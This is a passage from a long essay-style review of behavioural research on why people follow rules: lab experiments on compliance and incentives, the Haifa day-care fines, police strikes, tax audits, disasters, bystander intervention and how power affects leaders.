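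Without companions, 77% of participants waited on the second attempt. Obedient companions raised this figure only slightly, and the increase could have been chance. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered the figure by about eight percentage points, and when all six companions broke the rule, 55% still waited. Participants who had seen more violations were also slightly more likely to break the rule when they were alone again.

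Part of the effect may come from a change in what seems acceptable. In a separate experiment, observers watched six people jump the light, and 42% then thought that most people would find breaking the rule at least somewhat appropriate. The bad example seems to have made breaking the rule more acceptable to observers, but they still thought well of those who waited.

Good examples can have more influence than bad ones. Roycroft-Sherry describes an experiment by Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu (2020) in which groups of four decided what die roll to report for money. One rule-follower in a group of rule-breakers reduced the lying considerably, but one rule-breaker among rule-followers didn't increase it. This may differ from the traffic light case because group members had to agree on a report, so an honest member could object, whereas a person who waits at the light can't stop anyone else from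 going.

### What harm and punishment add

In the fourth set of experiments, the researchers put the missing reasons back one at a time. They first set aside $1 for the Red Cross, which the charity lost if the participant broke the rule. Then they added a 10% chance that the computer would inspect a rule-breaker and take all her earnings from the task, and in the last version they raised that chance to 90%. Everyone answered questions about the payments before starting. Separate participants made their choices in advance, and these choices show how many people follow the rule regardless of what others do.

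| Reasons to follow the rule | Followed it | Followed it whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| None from harm or punishment | 55% | 27% |
| A charity loses $1 if the rule is broken | 61% | 39% |
| The same, and a 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| The same, and a 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

The harm to the charity raised the share of people who followed the rule by about seven percentage points. The weak punishment added almost nothing, which makes sense financially because a rule-breaker would still earn about 77 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for waiting. When the risk of punishment was 90%, a rule-breaker's average earnings fell to about 9 cents, and the share of people who followed the rule rose by 16 points.

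Gächter and colleagues infer that respect for rules and social expectations explain most of the obedience, because 55% followed the rule before there was any other reason to. That is fair for this task, but the seven-point increase when the charity was added doesn't measure how much people care about harm. It leaves out anyone who would have waited for the sake of the Red Cross but was already waiting out of respect for the rule. If the researchers had begun with the charity and added the rule afterwards, concern for others might have looked much more important.

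The share of people who followed the rule whatever others did rose along with overall obedience. In the later versions, this share can't measure respect for the rule alone, because fear of punishment is also a good reason to ignore what others do. The punishment showed no sign of backfiring, unlike the rewards given to toddlers who had already been helping without them.

Even when a 90% risk of losing everything made it more profitable for everyone to obey the rule, 22% broke it. Some may have been gambling. About 6% of participants who made their choices in advance broke the rule in every case, which may have been defiance.

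### Were participants just obeying the experimenter?

People in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants. Stanley Milgram's volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks on an experimenter's instructions, so people may wait a few seconds at a red light for the same reason. The wording of the instructions made a difference in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's original task, where 62.5% of people waited at every light when the instructions stated a rule and 12.5% did when they left the rule out.

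Gächter and colleagues reply, as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov did earlier, that they want to study obedience to a demand, because every rule involves one. This is a good answer to the charge that the behaviour isn't real, but it doesn't settle whether people would obey a rule set by someone other than the experimenter.

*The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Each participant saw 20 coins, worth £0.10 each, disappear one per second. Pressing the space bar saved the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds. Some participants were not told who had chosen the rule. Others learned that it came from a supporter of their own party or of the opposing one.

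When the rule came with the instructions, 57.8% followed it, almost exactly the rate in the earlier traffic light experiments. When a supporter of their own party had chosen the rule, 52.6% followed it, compared with 52.3% when a political opponent had. Even among people who felt distant from that opponent, 48% obeyed. In a small pilot study, only a quarter of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said they would have chosen the rule themselves.

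The authority of the researchers therefore seems to account for only about five percentage points of the obedience. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers still passed the rule on and put it on the screen. In a review published with the traffic light paper by Gächter and colleagues, Kimbrough adds that rule-following in his own experiments was unrelated to how much people said they respected authority. Questionnaires are a weak test, though, since people may not know how readily they defer to others.

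Another reviewer worried that online workers depend on good ratings from the people who hire them, so some may have followed the rule for fear of a bad one. Students in a laboratory at Nottingham had no such ratings to protect, and 60.2% of them waited. However, the students, unlike the online workers, were known to the researchers, which gave them a different outside reason to obey. A procedure like Hoffman and colleagues' envelopes would remove both reasons.

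### Being alone doesn't remove expectations

Social expectations would remain even in complete secrecy. Gächter and colleagues therefore regard the 22–23% of participants who followed the rule in all five cases as a lower bound on the share who respect rules, because people who respond to others may also respect the rule.

The true figure could also be lower. Each participant considered either what others did or what others thought, but never both. A participant who would wait no matter how many people disapproved of jumping the light might still go if she saw nobody else waiting. The instructions also told participants in all five cases that waiting was the rule, so no case removed the expectation of whoever wrote the instructions.

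Following a rule unconditionally also doesn't show where the motive came from. Participants can't have been born with respect for a specific rule about a circle on a screen, and nobody had taught them that rule before. They may have internalised a general norm of following rules through years of school and work. They may also have an innate readiness to adopt whatever rules they meet, like the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet after seeing an action once. Experiments on adults can't separate these explanations, however carefully researchers remove other reasons to obey, because adults have spent their whole lives among rules.

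## Experiments on how incentives and habits change motivation

Adults already have norms when they enter the laboratory, but researchers can reward or punish them until they cooperate, then remove the incentives and measure how much cooperation remains. If some remains, police, teachers and employers may be able to produce motives that outlast their supervision. Incentives could also weaken people's existing motives, if those who start obeying for money or out of fear stop feeling that they ought to obey.

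### Does enforced cooperation carry over to new situations?

In *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. Some played under rules that favoured cooperation. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 5 and the other nothing. After each round, the same pair had a 7/8 chance of playing again, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Two players who kept cooperating could expect 32 units each. Someone who always cheated against a tit-for-tat player, who cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, could expect 12 units, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other seven.

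For the remaining participants, cheating a cooperator earned 6 units, and the chance of playing again was 1/8. Cheating therefore brought an immediate gain of 2 units, while the expected loss was only about 0.4, even if the other player never cooperated again. Cooperation became common under the rules that favoured it and rare under the other rules.

After less than 20 minutes of this, everyone made several one-off, anonymous decisions. In the dictator game, people who had played under the cooperative rules gave away 22.7% of the money, while the rest gave 9.5%. The cooperators were no richer by then, because the researchers had given them less money at the start. In an online repeat with 237 Americans, the figures were 27.4% and 16.5%. The recipients in the repeat had taken no part in the earlier games, so the givers can't have been repaying them.

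It is less clear what had changed in the participants. Everyone had first played under either cooperative or uncooperative rules, so the cooperative rules may have increased giving, or the uncooperative rules may have reduced it. People who had just seen most others cooperate may also have concluded that generosity was normal in this study, which would be a change in their social expectations rather than an internalised norm.

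A second experiment, with 122 people, is some evidence for a norm. Participants could pay to punish a stranger who had been selfish towards someone else, and those who had played under the cooperative rules spent more on punishment. A habit of cooperating wouldn't by itself make people want to punish others for not cooperating.

Players in these games gained by cooperating because they met again. *From good institutions to good norms* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) tested whether fines from a central authority have the same effect. In the experiment, 516 Americans played ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. In some groups, the computer had a 5% to 20% chance of inspecting each player, and it fined those it caught holding money back. Average contributions were 46% without inspections and 83% with them, and a 5% chance of inspection raised contributions about as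 much as a 20% chance.

The expected fine was too small to explain this. Players were fined 1.5 points for every point they held back, so with a 5% risk of being fined, holding back a point cost 0.075 points on average, while contributing it cost at least 0.5. The inspections may have worked mainly by making clear what players were supposed to do, or by convincing them that others would do it.

In a later dictator game with new partners, people from the inspected groups gave 32.4% of the money, while people from the other groups gave 25.3%. But people from the inspected groups were not clearly more willing to pay to punish a selfish stranger. This sample was much larger than Peysakhovich and Rand's, so enforced cooperation probably creates a habit of giving more reliably than it creates a conviction that everyone ought to give. The habit may also be fragile. Inspections raised giving by about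 12 percentage points when the dictator game came immediately afterwards, but by only about 3 when participants played the punishment game first, although this contrast could be due to chance.

Outside the laboratory, the connection looks weak. In two surveys, of 707 and 1,705 Americans, Stagnaro and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the police and courts gave more in the dictator game, but their confidence accounted for less than 1% of the differences in giving.

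### How long the carry-over lasts

Both research teams measured the carry-over within minutes of the incentives ending, and neither followed participants after the session. Peysakhovich and Rand mention two experiments by others in which the rules of a repeated game changed from favouring cooperation to discouraging it. Players cooperated more in their first decision under the new rules than in later ones, and cooperation soon fell to a very low level. The simple model of habit learning predicts this pattern when a reward stops.

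The type of incentive may affect how much people cooperate after it ends. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) compared temporary rewards and punishments in a public goods game. Fines produced the highest contributions while they lasted, but rewards had much stronger effects after they ended.

Peysakhovich and Rand reply that people outside the laboratory live under the same institutions every day, which constantly renews the habit. This is plausible, but a habit that needs constant renewal still depends on circumstances, even if it also affects behaviour where nobody is enforcing anything.

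Results from other research groups are mixed. According to Peysakhovich and Rand, the economists Bohnet and Huck found that people who had played repeatedly with the same partner were no more trusting in a later one-off game than people who had kept changing partners. Herz and Taubinsky found that experiencing strong market competition made people care much less about fairness in the ultimatum game, and that this effect lasted. People may therefore be able to learn selfishness in a laboratory at least as thoroughly as cooperation.

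### Is cooperation the quick response?

Rand explains the carry-over with the "social heuristics hypothesis", which is that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into a rule of thumb and apply it without thinking. Cooperation usually benefits them, so they cooperate by default and notice only on reflection that a stranger in a one-off game can't reward or punish them.

Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* describes Rand and Adam Bear's simulation of how such a default could evolve. The simulated players met either once or repeatedly and could give up some of their payoff to find out which. When most meetings were repeated, the most successful players cooperated by default, but they checked when doing so took little of their payoff, and cheated if the meeting was a one-off. The most successful players always cheated, without checking, when most meetings were one-offs.

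If people behave like this, they should cooperate more in one-off games when they have to decide quickly. Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported this effect in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In one experiment, some players in a public goods game had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least that long. Those who decided quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more.

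According to Nautilus, the same paper found that relying on intuition did not make people more generous if they had played such games before or distrusted most of the people in their lives. This suggests that the quick response depends on experience.

The 15-point difference leaves out everyone who missed the time limit, and it falls to 8.6 points when they are included. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories. About two thirds of the people who had to hurry took too long, while 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too soon. People under time pressure contributed 10.4 percentage points more than those who had to wait when the analysis included only participants who kept to the limits, but 0.4 points less when it included everyone.

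Excluding people who miss the time limit can create a false difference between the groups. Suppose that a third of people are quick by temperament and contribute 70% of their money, while the rest are slow and contribute 50%. If only the quick ones meet the 10-second limit, the average among those who meet it is 70%. Nearly everyone in the other group manages to wait, so the average there is about 57%. The groups would differ by 13 points even though the time limit had not changed anyone's decision.

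According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand accepted that the result raises important questions, but argued from further analyses that time pressure has a real effect. If most people ignored the time limit, the group's average would understate such an effect. But if hurrying had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the limit and had not affected anyone else's, the average for everyone under time pressure should have been about 3.5 points higher, but it was slightly lower. A small effect remains possible, but selection better explains most of the difference.

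Reviews of the wider literature have also found less evidence over time that intuition makes people cooperate. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation in one-off situations when researchers encouraged intuition over deliberation. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants and found a much weaker effect. That effect was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which participants may have taken as a hint to be kind. *Altruism, fast and slow?* found an overall effect of almost exactly zero across 60 experiments, slightly more of which pointed to selfishness as the intuitive response than to altruism.

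So there is no good evidence that people are generally cooperative on impulse and selfish on reflection, or the other way round. This weakens Rand's explanation of the carry-over, but not the evidence that carry-over occurs. His explanation still has some support from Peysakhovich and Rand's first experiment, which included three trick questions. For example, if two people's ages add up to 28 and one is 20 years older, the younger is 4, but many people answer 8. The carry-over was clear among the 65 participants who got at least one question wrong, but not among the 31 who got them all right. These groups are small, and people who are good at such puzzles may differ in other ways.

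### The day-care fines in Haifa

Incentives can also affect norms that people already follow. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. If a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

The researchers recorded lateness for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. After 12 weeks, those centres ended the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept recording lateness for another four weeks.

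| Period | Late pickups per week, centres with a fine | Late pickups per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Last four weeks of the fine (13–16) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with a fine and stayed high after the fine ended, while it changed little at the other centres. The centres with a fine were chosen at random, so the increase is unlikely to have had another cause.

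It is much less certain that the fine weakened a norm. Parents may at first have felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and then come to see the extra time as a service they could buy. This would be crowding out, in which payment or punishment reduces voluntary cooperation. But Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may have been selfish all along. In this explanation, parents didn't know before the fine how a manager would respond to repeated lateness, and may have feared that she would exclude their child. When she responded with only a small fine, they learned they had little to fear.

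Lateness could also have led to more lateness. If one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent adds little to her burden. Once lateness was common, each parent had less reason to hurry.

Parents kept coming late in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. The selfish explanation accounts for this more easily, because parents would not forget what they had learned about the manager. If the fine had replaced a norm with a price, removing it should have made lateness seem like taking advantage of the teacher again. To explain why parents didn't return to their old behaviour, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so citing the study as proof that fines destroy moral motives overstates what it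 found.

### Why other fines work

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began to fine parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

Parents in Asnières had helped design the fine, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the expense. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features. But the tougher penalties could have reduced lateness on their own, without any effect on parents' norms, and the study had no comparison group of towns without a fine.

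Parents in Asnières already had a strong habit of punctuality. Before the fine, only about 0.6% of pickups were late, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. If fines always displaced voluntary punctuality, the fine could have displaced more of it in Asnières than in Haifa.

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) and found that incentives sometimes strengthened people's willingness to act for others, which economists call crowding in, but more often weakened it. However, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses in which both punishments and rewards increased cooperation. An incentive can increase good behaviour overall even if it weakens the motive people had before.

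Suppose that a parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. If a 10-shekel fine removes that guilt, she has less reason to be punctual and comes late more often. A 30-shekel fine is enough to make her come on time even if it also removes her guilt. But if the guilt has gone and the centre then drops the fine, she has neither reason to be punctual. A fine that reduces lateness can therefore hide the loss of a norm for as long as the fine lasts. The fine in Asnières was still in force at the end of the period studied, so the fall in lateness doesn't show whether parents' sense of duty had grown stronger or weaker.

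Small payments do sometimes backfire as this example suggests. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, another study by Gneezy and Rustichini, tested children collecting for charity. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* reports that, compared with no payment, a small payment reduced the amount they collected and a large one left it about the same.

### What decides whether control builds a norm or displaces one

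The size of the incentive can't be the whole explanation, because Stagnaro and colleagues' tiny expected fines greatly increased cooperation. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* also found that small fines increased cooperation although cheating still paid better, and suggests that the fines may have drawn attention to misbehaviour. A fine can help strangers in a new game to develop an understanding of how to treat each other, but parents and teachers in Haifa already had one, which the fine may have replaced.

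The effect of an incentive probably also depends on what people infer from it. Deschamps and Pénin describe an experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation among people who had trusted each other a great deal at first. Participants seem to have taken the sanctions as a sign that others were unwilling to cooperate. An inspection that convinces people that everyone else will now pay their share should have the opposite effect. In Asnières, parents had helped to write the rule and knew why it existed, so they had less reason to see the fine as a price or an insult.

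This evidence suggests that control is most likely to support a norm when cooperation is not yet established and people come to expect it from one another. If people already cooperate willingly and see the incentive as a price or a sign of distrust, control is most likely to displace the norm. The 20-month-olds who helped less after receiving rewards fit this pattern, since they had been willing to help without them. But researchers have mostly inferred these conditions by comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways, and have seldom varied one condition at a time.

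There is also very little evidence about long-term effects. The laboratory studies followed people for minutes, and the Haifa study continued for only four weeks after the fine ended. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, note that little is known about whether even gentler methods, such as reminding people of what is right, have lasting effects.

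Some historical evidence suggests that institutions can change motives for generations. Peysakhovich and Rand cite research by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that Africans whose ancestors came from areas more affected by the slave trade are less trusting today. But the slave trade also changed much else that parents pass on to their children, including wealth and security. And although the finding shows that trust can stay low long after people had good reason to lose it, it isn't evidence that a few years of good enforcement could build trust.

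## Field evidence from weak enforcement, emergencies and unchecked power

Police strikes let researchers see how people in a city behave without police, which they could not arrange themselves. Researchers have also studied taxpayers whose income nobody else reports to the tax authority, crowds in emergencies, and officials with few checks on them. This evidence is harder to interpret than a laboratory experiment because several things usually change at once, but the temptations are much larger than a few dollars.

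Misbehaviour may increase when control weakens because people never held a norm against it and had obeyed only out of fear. They may also have held the norm but given in to temptation or followed other people's example. Or most people may have kept the norm while a few broke it. Crime figures seldom separate these cases, because a man who robs ten shops adds as much to the total as ten men who rob one each.

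### Police strikes in Montreal and Brazil

Montreal's 3,800 police officers stopped work on the morning of 7 October 1969. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and more than 450 break-ins that day. In the evening, taxi drivers angry about a limousine company's monopoly led a crowd to its garage and set vehicles on fire. A provincial police officer died in the shooting that followed. The crowd then moved downtown, where others joined in and looted shops. The city's police returned to work around midnight, under a special law.

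Nobody counted the offenders, but even a generous guess puts them at fewer than one in 200 of the city's roughly 1.2 million people. This guess assumes that three different people committed each of the roughly 490 robberies and break-ins, that all 800 people in the crowd at its peak took part in the violence, and that another 3,000 looted shops, for a total of about 5,300.

Time's *Canada City Without Cops*, written just after the strike, blamed a fairly small number of criminals, militant students and separatists for most of the damage. Less committed people joined in once the looting started, and ordinary citizens mostly just ran red lights. This was a journalist's impression, but it fits the estimate. Most people in Montreal seem to have followed the norm against theft, at least for 16 hours. We can't tell how many would have followed it for a month, or how many did so only because they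 were at home behind locked doors.

A longer strike began in February 2017 in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Brazil's military police, who patrol the streets, cannot legally strike, so officers' wives and other relatives blocked the barracks gates. Bachett and Caruso (2025), in *Greves policiais*, reconstructed events from news reports and interviews with residents. Killings in the state rose from the usual six or so a day to 8 on the first Saturday, 17 on the Sunday and 43 on the Monday, when looting also spread and soldiers began to arrive.

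Official and union counts range from 210 to 224 killings over the 22 days. At the usual rate there would have been 132, so the strike probably added 80 to 90. If a different person had committed each extra killing, the killers would have been about one in 45,000 of the state's roughly four million residents.

Many of the killers probably belonged to groups that were already violent. Bachett and Caruso mention disputes between gangs and suspected death squads, which may have had links to the strikers. Mancha (2022) tested the role of gangs with better data in *When the State steps down*. Across 29 strikes by military police between 2000 and 2019, killings were 45% above the average, but traffic deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not increase.

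Mancha then looked closely at a 2020 police strike in the state of Ceará, during which killings rose by an estimated 110% to 250% (Aziani, 2022, *What happens when the police go on strike?*). In the districts of Fortaleza, the state capital, where two gangs were fighting for control, about 70% of the additional people killed were suspected gang members. This is only indirect evidence about who the killers were. Killings had risen less during a 2011 strike, when a single gang dominated the area. The absence of police therefore seems to have mattered most where armed rivals had something to fight over. Fear of the police may have been the main restraint on those rivals, but their behaviour is poor evidence about everyone else's norms.

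Looting can spread much further. *As lutas hegemônicas nos saques em Abreu e Lima (PE) em 2014* (Benzaquen, 2021) describes 16 hours of looting during a police strike in a Brazilian town known for its many evangelical Christians. Men, women, children and old people took part. Shopkeepers recognised their own customers, and many looters had no criminal record. One looter said that seeing the community attack the shops had encouraged him.

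The next day, people began to bring back fridges, cookers and televisions. A man of 46 who returned a freezer said that he had not slept since taking it and was deeply ashamed. People seem to have held a norm against theft but broken it for a few hours because of temptation and the example of others. They also had reasons besides shame to return things. The police had promised not to arrest people who did so, and families and churches were pressing them to. Some looters left goods in the street or the cemetery, which would relieve a bad conscience but also get rid of evidence. The looters hardly ever attacked anyone, so the norm against violence held better than the norm against theft.

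A police strike also leaves much of social control in place. Residents of Espírito Santo organised patrols, and in one town they caught two robbers. Amaral (2020) reports that during a 2013 strike in Córdoba, Argentina, people put up barricades and attacked "suspects". Neighbours could still see what the honest majority in these places did, so the majority's honesty doesn't prove that they had internalised a norm.

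### Income that only the taxpayer reports

Tax returns allow a cleaner comparison, because the risk of getting caught varies between kinds of income in the same country and year. Danish employers and banks report what they pay people to the tax authority, so wages and interest are hard to hide. A self-employed plumber reports much of his income himself.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010; final version 2011) used an experiment in which the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

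Third parties had reported about 95% of all income. Out of every 100 kroner of income, Danes hid about 0.3 of the 95 that third parties had reported and about 1.9 of the remaining 5, or about 2% overall. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* summarises the researchers' conclusion that this low overall rate has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat. Without the breakdown by type of income, the rate could easily be mistaken for a sign of a strong national norm of honesty.

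The 37% is a share of income, not of people, so a few taxpayers who hid nearly everything would produce the same figure as many who each hid a third. People who want to hide income may also choose to work for themselves, so the difference between the two rates may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

A second part of the experiment avoids that problem. The tax authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning of a possible audit. Those taxpayers declared more of the income that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. People it had already audited also declared more the following year. So some Danes cheated when they thought they could, much as some diplomats parked illegally while they had immunity. The experiment can't show whether these Danes had no norm against cheating or had one and overrode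 it. It also can't show how many of the people who declared everything would have done so without fear of an audit.

### Disasters

Disasters also weaken enforcement, but they surround people with others who need help. From the 1960s onwards, the sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes sent teams to interview people after floods, earthquakes and explosions, mostly in the United States. They found that panic and looting were uncommon, and that neighbours did much of the early rescue work before any organisation arrived. The interviews may understate bad behaviour, because survivors may leave out the worst of their own. But rumours can also exaggerate it, as they did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when many of the reported murders in New Orleans's shelters turned out not to have happened.

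The pattern has exceptions. New York had little looting when the electricity failed in November 1965, but during a blackout in July 1977 people looted more than 1,600 shops and the police made over 3,000 arrests. The second blackout came on a hot night during hard economic times. Darkness made stealing easier in both years, so it can't be the whole explanation for the looting in 1977.

People also behave less well when helping others could kill them. On the *Titanic*, over 70% of the women survived but only about 20% of the men. The captain had ordered the crew to load women and children first, and officers enforced this. In *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson compared 18 shipwrecks and found that, unlike on the *Titanic*, women generally survived less often than men. Captains and crew survived more often than passengers. Women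 did better where the captain gave the order to save women and children first.

Survival is an imperfect measure of conduct, because a strong swimmer may live without pushing anyone aside. But the crews' higher survival rate is hard to reconcile with a norm of putting passengers first. Either many sailors had not internalised that norm, or fear overrode it when nobody was giving orders.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on camera

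In 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched without helping. Later research has cast doubt on those reports, but they led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to run an experiment in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one of them seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were also listening. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and usually explain it by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to the others to help.

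If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that none of them helps is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. The victim therefore has about an 84% chance of getting help, almost the same as with one listener. So the result doesn't imply that victims are worse off in a crowd, although people often interpret it that way.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used surveillance footage of 219 arguments and fights in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, to measure how often victims get help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, with no clear difference between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

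Earlier estimates, mostly from police files and observers in bars, had ranged from 11% to 74%. Police files probably understate how often people help. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out that the police may never hear about a fight that bystanders have stopped. The cameras recorded such fights too.

The 90.9% is the share of conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened. But on average only 3.8 of the 16.3 bystanders at a conflict did so, and about three quarters did not. Some of those may have seen that others were already dealing with it. The researchers also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions and included mild conflicts, such as a heated argument. They treated everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, so many of the helpers may have been pulling away a friend.

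In another study, Lasse Liebst and colleagues examined 764 bystanders to 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen. People who knew someone in the conflict were more likely to intervene, and this made a bigger difference than the number of people present. Each individual was also less likely to intervene when more people were there, as in Darley and Latané's experiment. That laboratory finding is compatible with the footage, because a crowd can include enough people that someone usually intervenes even when each person is less likely to.

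Inaction in the laboratory is thus poor evidence that people lack concern for victims, because most of the students who thought nobody else could help did help. Those who thought others were listening were probably just as concerned, but the presence of others partly overrode their concern. The footage is good evidence that some people will take a risk to stop violence without any official telling them to. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because they acted in front of an audience, often in nightlife areas. PsyPost's *Cross national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that drink may have made them bolder there.

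### Does power change people, reveal them or attract a certain kind?

Other people can still punish bystanders and taxpayers, but they may be unable to punish rulers and bosses, many of whom behave badly. Suppose an honest clerk becomes mayor and, years later, steals from the school budget. Holding office may have changed him, he may always have been willing to steal but never had the chance, or he may have run for mayor because he wanted the money. If he ran for the money, a town could get honest mayors by picking residents at random, but if holding office changed him, even those mayors would become corrupt in time.

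Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning power in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders in an experimental game decided how much money they and their followers received. They could choose an option that paid them more but left the group as a whole with less. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more options to choose from. In a first experiment with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

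A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders' decisions over time. Leaders who had scored higher on a test of honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power later. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone.

Chance decided who had power, so attraction to power can't explain the difference. The honest leaders later became less honest, which looks like power overriding a norm they held. It is less clear that power changed their character, because more options for taking money also meant more temptation, and leaders may have learned that nothing happened to those who took it.

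Other experiments suggest that power mainly reveals differences between people. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues had some students write about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Everyone could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a lottery, which would be cancelled if the pool ran out. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while those who cared a lot took about 5.5. But remembering power is a weak substitute for having it, and many experiments using such reminders have failed to replicate.

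The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is a much more famous demonstration that power changes people, but it is poor evidence. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the researchers had coached the guards. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) tested who volunteers for such a study by placing one newspaper advertisement for a "psychological study of prison life" and another that left out "of prison life". The people who answered the first were more aggressive and authoritarian, and less empathetic, than those who answered the second. So even randomly assigning the role of guard can't rule out that the study attracted people already prone to mistreating others, if everyone in it volunteered for a prison study.

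The kind of people who seek public office depends on what they expect from it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had university students in India roll dice in private for money, and those who reported implausibly good rolls were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where dishonest students preferred the private sector. Public office may attract people who want bribes in places where officials are known to take them.

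### Mayors and monarchs

Checks on power also matter once someone is in office. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government chose by lottery to audit (*Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, 2011). Mayors who could stand for re-election had misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their second and last term. Second-term mayors had also been in power longer, so the gap alone doesn't show whether they took more because they no longer faced re-election or because they had gradually changed in office. Still, the prospect of facing voters again seems to have restrained some mayors whose own norms were not enough to do so.

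National rulers are harder to compare, because nobody assigns countries to them at random. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued that King Leopold II of Belgium comes closest to a comparison of one man under two systems. In Belgium, Leopold needed the support of parliament, and during his reign the country limited child labour and gave more men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo, where he answered to almost nobody. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villagers to collect rubber, and many historians think millions died.

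The same man ruled Belgium and the Congo, so differences in character between rulers can't explain the contrast. Ruling the Congo may not have changed him either, because he seems to have wanted a profitable colony long before he had one. He may never have believed that his duties to Belgians extended to Africans, in which case he had no such norm to override. He also never visited the Congo, so an innate reaction to other people's suffering had little chance to restrain him.

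Individual character probably matters more when there are few checks on it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (*Do Leaders Matter?*, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of the change in leadership was close to random. Economic growth often shifted, for better or worse, after the death of an autocrat, but not after the death of a democratic leader. This is what we would expect if differences between rulers have more effect when checks are weak, although growth does not measure kindness. If so, the cruelty of particular dictators is weak evidence about what most people would do with the same power, especially since many dictators fought their way into office. For the same reason, it is hard to forecast how people who might control powerful AI would behave.

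## How consistent people are across situations

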